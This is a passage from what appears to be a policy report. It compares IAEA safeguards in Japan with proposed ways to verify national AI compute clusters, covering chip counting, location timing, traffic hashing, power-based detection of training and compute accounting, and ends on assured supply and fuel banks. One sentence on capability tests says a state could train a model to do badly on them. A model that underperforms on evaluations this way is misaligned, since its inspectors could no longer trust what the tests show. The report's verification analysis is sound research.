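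Japan tested these procedures with the IAEA before the Protocol took effect, so both sides could work out how to protect commercial secrets. Between November 2000 and the end of 2018, the IAEA made 455 such visits in Japan. About nine in ten served to confirm that there was no undeclared material or activity at nuclear sites and related locations. The IAEA made another 25 visits in 2025.

The Protocol also changed how the IAEA inspects declared plants. Once the agency had some assurance that Japan had no secret plants, it could replace many routine inspections with random visits at short notice. A country would have to reprocess ordinary spent fuel to get plutonium for a bomb, so evidence that it has no secret plant for doing this makes its spent fuel less worrying. The IAEA began this approach in Japan in 2004 and extended it to every site by 2011, which reduced the inspection work at many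 reactors and uranium fuel plants.

This kind of search can build confidence but can't prove that nothing is hidden. It also depends on cooperation, since inspectors can visit a place only if they have reason to ask about it and the state lets them in. Japan has cooperated unusually well. It voluntarily gives the IAEA English translations of relevant press reports, and declares even quantities of nuclear material small enough to be exempt.

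### What the inspections cost

The IAEA carries out more field inspection in Japan than in any other country, and Japan also pays for its own national system. The Nuclear Material Control Center had about 160 staff and a budget of 3.1 billion yen in fiscal 2018, about $26 million at the exchange rate the regulator used. In 2025 national inspectors spent 1,954 person-days at Japan's nuclear sites, or about nine people working full-time. Much of the centre's other work is processing reports and analysing samples.

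More than a third of those person-days, 717, went to reprocessing facilities, although none reprocessed any fuel that year because Tokai had closed and Rokkasho was still unfinished. Inspection effort depends on how much plutonium a plant holds as well as how busy it is, so inspections begin long before a plant produces anything and continue long after it stops.

The national figures exclude the IAEA's own spending and the operators' costs for measuring equipment, record-keeping and interruptions to production. Inspection still costs far less than the plants. The World Nuclear Association puts Rokkasho's total cost at 2.94 trillion yen as of 2017, nearly a thousand times the centre's annual budget for the whole country. That budget would have bought about 840 H100 chips in 2025.

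### The stockpile and the delays at Rokkasho

Japan's stock of separated plutonium was about 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025). Of this, 8.6 tonnes was in Japan and 35.8 tonnes was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel. The stock has fallen only slightly from about 47 tonnes in 2018, when Japan promised to reduce it, and Japanese reactors used none of it in 2024.

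Japan recovered no more plutonium in 2025, but France shipped it 32 MOX fuel assemblies containing nearly 1.3 tonnes, which moved some of Japan's overseas stock home. In August 2026, WION's *China Sounds Nuclear Alarm Over Japan’s 44-Tonne Plutonium Stockpile* (2026) reported Chinese concern about the stockpile. The 8.6 tonnes held in Japan at the end of 2024 is by itself more than 1,000 significant quantities.

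Japan's Atomic Energy Commission has also published less detail since the figures for the end of 2022, combining different operators' plutonium holdings instead of listing each plant and process, according to Matsukubo's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as of Dec. 31, 2024)*. The IAEA still receives the detailed accounts, but Japanese citizens and foreign experts have less information with which to check the government's claims.

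The Rokkasho plant is meant to turn Japan's spent fuel into new fuel, but it has been under construction since 1993. In August 2024 its operator announced the 27th delay, to fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027*, 2024). Under the January 2026 plan, the plant would produce its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028 and reach 3.2 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*, 2026).

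Even the March 2027 date is in doubt. Adnkronos' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the safety review was about six months behind, and that it was unclear whether the regulator would let the operator finish the plant before it had proved that the plant's waste furnace worked. The operator finished presenting its case in June. In September, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a Japan Times article reposted by the campaign site nuclear-news, reported that the fuel cycle policy still had no clear path forward.

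If Rokkasho runs as planned, it will recover 3.2 tonnes of plutonium in fiscal 2030, but the neighbouring plant will use only 2.0 tonnes to make its first MOX fuel. Unless reactors use enough of the MOX fuel from Europe to make up the difference, the stockpile will grow and Japan will break its 2018 promise.

### Does Japan keep a weapons option?

Critics suspect that Japan keeps this expensive and much-delayed programme because it could one day supply a bomb, and they have some historical evidence. A 1969 foreign ministry policy paper recommended that Japan go without nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical ability to make them. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato's government also commissioned secret studies between 1968 and 1970, which found that Japan could build nuclear weapons but would be wiser not to. In 2002 Ichiro Ozawa, an opposition leader, said publicly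 that Japan could easily acquire them.

*Dynamic institutionalization*, a study of the origins of Japan's nuclear policy, however, finds no deliberate strategy to create a weapons option. It attributes the fuel cycle mainly to domestic politics and the lack of a permanent solution for spent fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023) also lists spent fuel first among the reasons. The cooling pools at power stations have limited space, and Rokkasho's own 3,000-tonne pool is almost full. If Japan gave up reprocessing, Aomori, Rokkasho's host prefecture, could insist that the power companies take their fuel back. Reactors with nowhere to put their spent fuel would have to shut down.

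The domestic explanation fits the recent history better. Japan already has several tonnes of plutonium at home, so a government that mainly wanted it for weapons would gain little from another plant and would be unlikely to tolerate 27 delays. Whatever the motive, Japan has the plutonium, the engineers, and rockets that can reach orbit, but it would still need to design and build a warhead. That would take three to five years, according to an internal government study that the newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported in 2006. The IAEA would probably notice the removal of a large amount of plutonium well before the warhead was finished.

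IAEA safeguards can reveal to other governments that Japan has broken its promise to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes, perhaps in time for them to respond, but they can't make Japan keep it. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, therefore claims too much when it states that safeguards guarantee peaceful use.

Japan has nevertheless kept its commitments for almost 50 years. That shows a state can run a sensitive fuel cycle under inspection for decades without building a bomb. Japan's record is much weaker evidence that inspection is why it didn't build one. As far as anyone knows, Japan has never tried to divert plutonium, so inspectors at Tokai and Rokkasho have never had to catch a government trying to deceive them.

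Japan also had strong reasons not to cheat. *Dynamic institutionalization* attributes its restraint to a judgment that relying on American nuclear weapons is the best way to guarantee its security, as long as the American promise remains credible. The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki left strong public opposition to nuclear weapons. If it broke the rules, Japan could also lose its imported uranium, its export markets and its alliance with the United States. The United States gave its most generous terms to a country with these incentives, and has not given the same consent to South Korea, another close ally. A state with a hostile neighbour and no protector might behave differently under the same inspections, whether its plant made plutonium or trained AI models.

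Some of Japan's reasons for restraint are now less certain. In December 2025 a government security adviser said that, in their personal opinion, Japan should have nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi called for a more open debate about them (Johnson, 2026, *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*). The government is considering whether to revise the "three non-nuclear principles" of 1967, under which Japan will not make, possess or host nuclear weapons. In an April Asahi Shimbun poll, 75 per cent of respondents wanted to keep the principles and 21 per cent wanted to revise them.

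So far the debate is mainly about whether to let American nuclear weapons into the country, according to *Takaichi, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, and a Strained US Nuclear Umbrella* (2026), an article from The Diplomat reposted by nuclear-news. Admitting them would end one of the three principles without breaking Japan's safeguards agreement or affecting its fuel cycle. In August Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Japan "maintains" the principles, but would not say whether the government's revised security strategy, due by the end of 2026, would still affirm them.

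## What inspectors could verify at a national AI cluster

Suppose a state that has accepted a compute threshold declares a national cluster of 10,000 H100s, which would take 289 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The state says it will use the cluster to run finished models for its ministries and to train small models of its own. As at Rokkasho, inspectors start from the owner's declaration and test part of it at each later step.

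| Step | What inspectors measure | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register and count the chips | Serial numbers and replies from working chips | Usable now |
| Confirm that the chips stay | Camera images, seals and response times | Cameras usable now, response times in development |
| Record what enters and leaves | A digital fingerprint of the network traffic | Designed, but not tested in hardware |
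| Identify the kind of work | Electric current or power | Tests on single chips and in simulation |
| Check the declared work | Whether a repeat gives the same result | Tests on small and medium-sized models |
| Search for undeclared clusters | Satellite images, electricity use and sales records | Usable now for large sites |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Inspectors can already visit sites and read power meters. The least mature tools are the ones a treaty would need most, such as cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model and counters inside each chip that record its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip tools, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread.

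These ratings are Ansari's reading of published work, but Scher and Thiergart also found that most methods need years of development. They add that physical access can often replace missing technology. A regime that started soon would therefore rely mainly on people, cameras and meters inside a building owned by the state under inspection.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors would first need a register of every chip in the cluster. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how American officials or private auditors could check one. The operator sends an inventory with serial numbers and a rack plan, and inspectors check a random sample of chips against the list. If the state had removed 1 per cent of its 10,000 chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one missing chip.

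Serial numbers are easy to fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already sent to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

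Inspectors can guard against replicas by testing that the equipment runs. A stronger check is to have a running chip sign a message with a secret key that its maker built in, though inspectors must then trust the maker's records and the secrecy of the key. A government that owns the chip might be able to extract the key with advanced laboratory equipment, because Nvidia did not design this feature to resist an owner with such equipment.

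Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by small manufacturing differences. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and can serve as a fingerprint. Among 24 H200s (the H100's successor), a single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs always did. A test this small can't show whether fingerprints would stay distinct among tens of thousands of chips, or stable as a chip ages and heats up.

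### Keeping the chips in place

Inspectors also need to know that the chips they counted stay in place. They can already check this with cameras, seals and guarded exits, and Scher and Thiergart point to nuclear arms treaties as a precedent for such joint monitoring. But the video feed could be faked, which AI has made easier, and the state might worry about what else the cameras record.

Inspectors could check a chip's location remotely by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away, or about 1,000 km if the signal travels through ordinary optical fibre. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version of this check, and in March 2026 a committee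 of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported chips.

This method suits export control, where the question is whether a chip has left the country. It is less useful at a national cluster, because the state would more likely move chips to another building within its territory. A hidden site 50 km away would add only about half a millisecond to the reply time. Combining the timing with fingerprints could make the location less precise, because each fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to compute. A 1 per cent variation in that time would make the chip's location uncertain by more than 4,000 km.

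Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already swap out some chips during repairs, so the disruption would be small. A government would probably accept the request more readily from an international inspectorate than from the United States.

### Recording what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway device on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. The device computes hashes of the traffic, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal them. Inspectors keep the hashes, while the state keeps the data. Later, inspectors pick hashes at random, and the state must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data against the declared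 work. If the state had misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching it, however much traffic the cluster handled.

Hashes alone would not stop a state from hiding messages in the headers of data packets or in the timing between packets. The device therefore overwrites the free fields in the headers with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. If one side chose the random numbers, it could hide messages in them, so each side commits to a number before learning the other's, and the device combines the two.

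The state and the inspectors don't have to trust each other's processors. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The state can confirm that inspectors receive only hashes, and inspectors can confirm that the state's equipment has not altered the hashes.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's own answers. Rounding can make repeated runs differ slightly, so a checker has to tolerate small deviations, in which a state could hide about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a state using 200,000 chips at full capacity could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, it would take about 46 days with 10,000 chips. Making repeated runs match exactly would close most of this leak.

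The design has two other gaps that matter at a government site. It does not limit what a state could hide in incoming data, such as a stolen model disguised as users' requests. It also assumes that no other channel exists, but an employee could carry a model out on a disk. The paper leaves physical monitoring to other work and does not cover undeclared computing power. The device has not been built, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

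A simpler option is to restrict the network. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between them. The slow links would carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips exchange in ordinary large-scale training. A single pod of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could perform 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model in 23 days. Ansari reports that newer training methods need far less communication, and that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

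### Telling training from other work

The electric current a chip draws gives some indication of the work it is doing. In a training step, a model processes data, calculates how each parameter should change and then updates the parameters, while a model that is only answering questions (known as inference) just processes data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy.

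The researchers then disguised training in four ways. After learning from examples of the other disguises, the detector caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth mixed small updates to a few parameters with ordinary inference, and detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

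In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current during declared work and flagged anything that differed from it, a method that needed no examples of forbidden work. On one H200, it caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, the method caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

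That would be a good result for one chip, but at the same rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, which a large training run should cause. The method also depends on a reference recording that the owner hasn't tampered with, and inspectors have to make it on the owner's chips. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of reference data, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no alarm on permitted work. It still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem.

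A meter on the building's power supply would be less intrusive than a probe on every chip. About once a second in a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. From five minutes of data, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

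The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. At that rate, a 289-day run would take between 18 months and three years. All the power data came from a simulated data centre. Other machines with a similar rhythm could also set off the detector.

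These methods would be most useful at a cluster whose owner had promised not to train models at all. If the state may train small models, inspectors can't use power readings to tell a permitted run from the start of a forbidden one. They might also mistake reinforcement learning for inference, because it consists largely of generating answers. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings did not include reinforcement learning.

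### Checking the declared work

Inspectors therefore need to know how much computing each job used. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of compute accounting in which the operator logs every job and inspectors verify as many as they can. The remaining unverified chip-hours must be too few for a forbidden run. A cluster of 10,000 H100s provides about 88 million chip-hours a year.

| Forbidden run | Share of the year's chip-hours it needs | Share inspectors must account for |
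|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 79% | More than 21% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.9% | More than 92% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.8% | More than 99.2% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 0.08% | More than 99.92% |

At a threshold of 10²⁶, inspectors could leave most of the cluster's work unexamined. At MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, they would have to account for nearly all of it, including the hours when chips were idle. If the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of six each year, a regime has to lower its threshold by about one row of this table every 15 months to guard against the same ability.

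To verify a job, inspectors repeat part of it and compare the results, as in Shavit's scheme. They need to check only a sample of the work. If the state had falsely described 0.8 per cent of its chip-hours, about 380 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false description.

Recent tests of this kind of replay are encouraging. *ReplayAudit* (2026) repeated 2,100 steps of further training on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every result matched to the last bit. The settings that made this possible slowed each step by roughly 9 to 13 per cent. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the checker's work by taking quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour during training and replaying only occasional sections. Liu and Sharma tested this on models of up to 2 billion parameters. The models in both tests were much smaller than Kimi K3, which is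 200 times the size of the largest.

Computations are hard to reproduce exactly on different equipment. *OVIG* (2026) notes that an honest developer and an honest checker can get slightly different results, partly because chips may add numbers in a different order. The checker must therefore allow a margin of error, and a dishonest operator can try to hide something within it. Inspectors can avoid this problem by using the same type of chip, software and settings as the operator.

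Agreeing on a facility to do the checking is harder. It would need the state's code, data and model, so the state must trust it not to leak anything, and the inspectors must trust its results. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". In some scenarios they consider, a government would guard its AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

### Searching for undeclared clusters

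Even a perfect inspection of the declared cluster would be of little use if the state had another, undeclared one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring and finding hidden ones. They compared eight sets of proposals and found that these mostly addressed chips already under monitoring. They expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

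How hard a site is to detect depends on its size. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of automatic satellite-image analysis that found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

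These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out actively concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner and estimates that about a million would remain unexplained after a more thorough search. The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

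More efficient training could soon make satellite searches inadequate for verification. A 90-day training run to 10²⁶ FLOP takes 32,000 H100s, and satellites can usually find a site of that size if nobody conceals it. If the compute needed for the same capability fell sixfold in a year, about 5,400 H100s would be enough, and satellite searches are unreliable for sites that small.

Inspectors would then depend more on tracking chips from the factory and on people who know about a secret site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats personnel-based checks as separate layers of verification, alongside tools on and around the chips. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective. These methods may work less well in a national project, where an employee who spoke to foreign inspectors could face prosecution for revealing state secrets.

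### Who can switch the chips off

Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitored chips a solvable problem partly because inspectors could, as a last resort, have the whole site shut down. That last resort is least dependable at a national cluster, where the state controls the building and its electricity. Their paper assesses only technical feasibility and sets aside sovereignty objections and the question of how rival powers would check each other.

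Ansari describes proposed chip designs with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. The chip needs a signed digital licence to continue. In one design, thousands of small circuit blocks each stop part of the chip when the licence runs out. Another design slows the chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Nobody has yet built such a system to a standard that would withstand a hostile government. An H100 already contains a key that can be used to verify its identity, but its owner does not need a foreign licence to keep using it.

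Whoever signed the licences could switch off the cluster. If the United States signed them, a state that bought chips to avoid another cut-off like the one in June 2026 could still be cut off from hardware it had paid for. Ansari says the main objection to remote shutdown is political, and notes that the IAEA has no power to disable a nuclear plant remotely. Some proposals would require all or most of a group of governments to approve certain operations, but no one has worked out the details. This might not reassure a state with many rivals in the group.

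On-chip controls that only record what a chip does would be easier to accept because they would give inspectors evidence without giving anyone a way to shut the chip down remotely. But the regime would then have to rely on outside pressure to stop a violation.

Even a recording device has to resist tampering by its owner. Ansari expects that a government with a specialised laboratory could alter individual chips, but that altering thousands would be impractical. The aim should therefore be to make tampering leave evidence, as it does with IAEA seals. A weakness introduced during design or manufacturing would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run. The buying state has the same worry about the chipmaker and its government, so both sides would want to examine the security features before installation.

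### State secrets and the loss of access

A national cluster may hold tax records, intelligence files or military software, and some inspection tools could expose them. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design and weights, and to reconstruct users' text. A probe that measures current for an inspector could therefore also be used for espionage.

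Less frequent measurements should reveal less about a state's work. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked nearly as well after they reduced the number of readings 256-fold. The simulated building meter needs only two readings a second, so it would be easier for a state to accept. A state could also ask to keep its most sensitive work on a small exempt cluster. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the compute needed to train an equally able model fell sixfold each year, after two years the same cluster could train one in about 80 days. Any exemption would therefore need regular review.

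If the state expelled the inspectors, the chips would keep working. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips with no spares would lose about 45 in a year. A ban on new sales would hurt the state's programme over several years, as Belfield argues, but it would not interrupt a 289-day run.

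The inspectors would still know how many chips the state had and what it had trained before they left. Satellites could show that the site was still in use, but not what it was being used for. Other governments would be warned immediately, but would have perhaps only a month to respond if the state already had a permitted model just under the threshold. Capping the size of national clusters or keeping permitted models well below the threshold would give them more time.

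### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers. A complete count therefore has none of the measurement error that limits plutonium accounting at a reprocessing plant. The operator can also log a computation exactly, and another machine with the same hardware and settings can reproduce it bit for bit. A large cluster is hard to run unnoticed because it needs so much power and cooling.

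Other physical differences make nuclear work easier to inspect than AI training. Ansari notes that detectors at borders can pick up radiation from nuclear material, but chips give off no such signal. Swabs can reveal traces of nuclear work even after a clean-up, but a training run leaves no comparable residue in the building once the operator has erased the files.

Model weights are also harder to control than nuclear material. Plutonium that goes into a bomb is missing from the store, and reactor fuel is used up, but someone can copy a model's weights without removing anything, and the copy works as well as the original. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, which fits on a portable drive. Files this large may be easier to notice when sent over a network, but inspectors can't tell how many copies of a model exist by checking that every chip is in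 the right place.

An operator can also switch a cluster to a different use within hours, whereas the IAEA estimates that turning Rokkasho's plutonium mixture into weapon parts would take one to three weeks. A long training run would still give inspectors time to notice the switch, but further training of a nearly finished model might not.

AI has no agreed equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to limit total training compute, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The nuclear figure has stayed useful because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. A compute figure would depend on which abilities governments considered dangerous, and would fall as training methods improved. Until governments agree on one, inspectors can't say how many missing chips matter, how much unexplained computing to tolerate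 or how quickly they need to detect a violation.

### Inspecting what a model can do

Governments could ask inspectors to test models as well as count operations. The joint call of September 2026 took this approach by proposing capability thresholds. Scher and Thiergart identify three requirements: inspectors must test the right model, both sides must keep their secrets, and the tests must measure what they are meant to.

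A secure area inside the chip could help with the first two. It would run only code both sides had approved, and would keep inspectors from copying the model and the state from reading the test questions. Inspectors could check that the tested model was the one in daily use by comparing hashes of the two sets of weights. Ansari reported in April 2026 that this kind of protection did not yet work across the many chips a large model needs, and existing chips may not withstand an attack by a government that owns them.

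Better hardware would help less with the third requirement. Capability tests can miss abilities, and a state could train its model to do badly on them. A model that passed could also gain a dangerous ability from a few hours of further training. Inspectors would therefore still need the compute records to see what happened to the model after testing.

Inspectors could also examine the training data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests limiting how much AI-written text developers use, and enforcing the limit with software that recognises such text. The software might reveal distillation, which a count of operations would miss. But a government that trained a model on medical records or intelligence reports would probably resist an inspection of its data more strongly than a count of its chips.

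A practical regime could use a compute threshold to decide which models to test, so that inspectors would not have to examine every small model in a ministry. It would also need to test some models below the threshold. If one of them did much better than expected, inspectors would have a reason to lower the threshold before other states trained similar models.

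## What hosted or shared access would have to guarantee

If most states agreed not to build national clusters, inspectors would have far fewer to watch. But a state that accepts concentrated access gives up its own means of training, so it needs assured supply, meaning a promise that nobody will cut it off for political reasons. The loss of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave governments good reason to ask what would back such a promise.

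### Four forms of access

| Form | What the recipient gets | Who can cut it off | What stays under central control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial access | Answers from a model on the host's servers, on ordinary customers' terms | The developer or its government | Weights, chips, updates and records of use |
| Trusted-partner agreement | Promised access, including to restricted models | The host government, at some diplomatic cost | All of the above, and the choice of partners |
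| Copy of the weights in the recipient's country | A model that runs on domestic machines | Nobody at once, unless the copy needs a foreign key | Training of new models |
| Jointly owned cluster | A share of the computing power and a vote on its use | The state where the cluster stands, or more slowly the chip supplier | Training at one site, and possibly the methods |

The guarantee generally gets stronger further down the table, but a jointly owned cluster in another country may be less secure than a copy of the weights held at home.

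A local copy is the first form of access that a state could keep using after a dispute with the host, but it also loosens central control the most. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a state would need at least 35 of them to hold a model the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter. That is more than twice the number MIRI's draft lets anyone keep undeclared. A state that wanted to serve its ministries might have 1,000. Since it would also have the weights, it could use those chips to exceed the draft's cap on further training, 10²³ FLOP, in about three days.

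The host could encrypt the copy so that it runs only with a key the host renews every month. That would protect the weights, but the host could still end the service by withholding the key, much as it can with a model on its own servers.

### Why the host's promise is weak

A promise of access matters most when the host would gain by breaking it. Cutting off access might give the host leverage in a trade dispute, for example, but it would also lose the host sales, provoke retaliation and damage its reputation. The host has reason to keep its word only while those losses would outweigh the gain. The recipient can't measure either the gain or the losses, and both can change with an election.

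For the recipient, let r be the yearly chance of a cut-off, L the loss from one, and K the yearly cost of having its own capability. Relying on the host is cheaper only if

r × L < K

If r is 5 per cent, the chance of at least one cut-off is 40 per cent over ten years and 79 per cent over thirty. L also grows after the state signs, as more hospitals and ministries come to depend on the model.

Stocks outside the host's reach lower L. They also lower G, because threatening a state with reserves gains less. A rule that lets someone other than the host decide when to release those stocks makes the release harder to block. Mutual dependence raises C, since the host would lose something it needs.

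In June 2026, part of C was a technical accident, because American customers also lost access to the models. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a host will be able to exclude foreigners without upsetting its own voters and companies.

### What nuclear experts asked for

Buyers of nuclear fuel have worried since the 1960s that suppliers would cut them off for political reasons. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, asked a group of experts whether shared arrangements could limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing while assuring supply. Their report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), lists seven conditions that partners might demand, each of which has a rough equivalent in AI.

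| Condition for nuclear fuel | Equivalent for hosted AI |
|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Frontier developers under more than one government |
| Suppliers' consent in advance | Export permission that also covers future models |
| Material free of national control | Models and chips that no single state can recall |
| Reserve capacity for emergencies | Spare chips with a recent model ready to run |
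| Timely and non-discriminatory release | A fixed deadline and the same rules for all members |
| Fair emergency prices | Prices close to what other customers pay |
| A neutral judge of the recipient's conduct | An inspectorate that the host does not control |

Buyers of nuclear fuel started from a much better position than states buying access to AI models. Enrichment plants had spare capacity in 2005, and one Finnish power station had bought enrichment from three companies within two years. A state that buys from both Anthropic and OpenAI still depends on the US government. Chinese open-weight models are the main alternative.

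The experts also considered a "virtual" fuel bank, in which suppliers would promise to cover for one another without setting fuel aside. They saw that the fuel would remain in the countries that nervous buyers trusted least. A mutual backup agreement among American AI companies would have the same weakness, because the US government could stop them all with a single order.

Even a perfect guarantee would not satisfy every state. The IAEA group gave four possible civilian motives for building an enrichment plant: less dependence on foreigners, bad experiences with suppliers, prestige and industrial benefits, and the hope of producing more cheaply than others. Assured supply addresses only the first two. Similarly, a government that wants a national AI industry, or a model that works well in its own language, would have reason to keep building its own models even with reliable access to someone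 else's.

### What developing countries objected to

Many developing countries suspected that fuel guarantees were really meant to restrict enrichment. The G-77 (2009), a bloc of developing countries, told the IAEA's board that every state had a sovereign right to develop its own fuel cycle. It opposed any guarantee designed to discourage states from using that right.

The bloc also had practical objections. Reactors need finished fuel assemblies, often to a manufacturer's proprietary design, so a state without a fabrication plant could not quickly use enriched uranium from a bank. A supplier that cut off a customer for political reasons could blame a technical or commercial problem, leaving no grounds to open the bank. The supplier might also try to block the release of the uranium inside the IAEA. And the draft rules excluded any state with a safeguards report before the board, even if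 the report rested on an allegation.

These objections apply well to AI. Model weights are little use to a state without the chips, software and staff to run them. A host that wanted to punish a customer could cut off its access and call this a safety measure, and outsiders would find it hard to prove otherwise.

According to Harvey's *From Theory to Reality*, the Non-Aligned Movement, which has more than 100 members, made a similar case at the 2010 NPT review conference. Within a year the IAEA's board had nevertheless approved three schemes: a Russian fuel reserve, a bank of the IAEA's own, and a British "enrichment bond" under which suppliers commit in advance to issuing export licences. Sceptical states had used their influence to keep the conditions light. None of the three schemes requires a recipient to accept the Additional Protocol, and a state can draw on either reserve even if it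 enriches uranium itself.

The 2005 group had expected recipients to give up enrichment for at least as long as their supply contract lasted. The reserves the board approved did not require this. Harvey defends the lighter conditions on the grounds that they let more states rely on the market, and some may then decide not to build enrichment plants. But a compute regime would need the requirement, because it would offer access in return for states agreeing not to build large clusters. The nuclear precedent suggests that states will accept a guarantee much more readily if they don't have to give up anything for it.

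### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. It opened in October 2019 and was full by December. The IAEA owns the uranium, which could fuel a large city for three years. States pledged about $100 million, and Warren Buffett gave $50 million.

A state can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its fuel supply and it can't get fuel any other way. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no open safeguards questions before the board. The IAEA must also have concluded that the state has not diverted any declared nuclear material.

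The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports, citing the host plant, that no state had asked for any of the fuel since the bank opened. A last resort should rarely be needed, so the lack of requests doesn't make the bank a failure, and the bank's existence may discourage suppliers from threatening to withhold fuel. But without a request, nobody knows whether the bank would deliver in a real dispute, and it is hard to name a state that gave up enrichment because of it.

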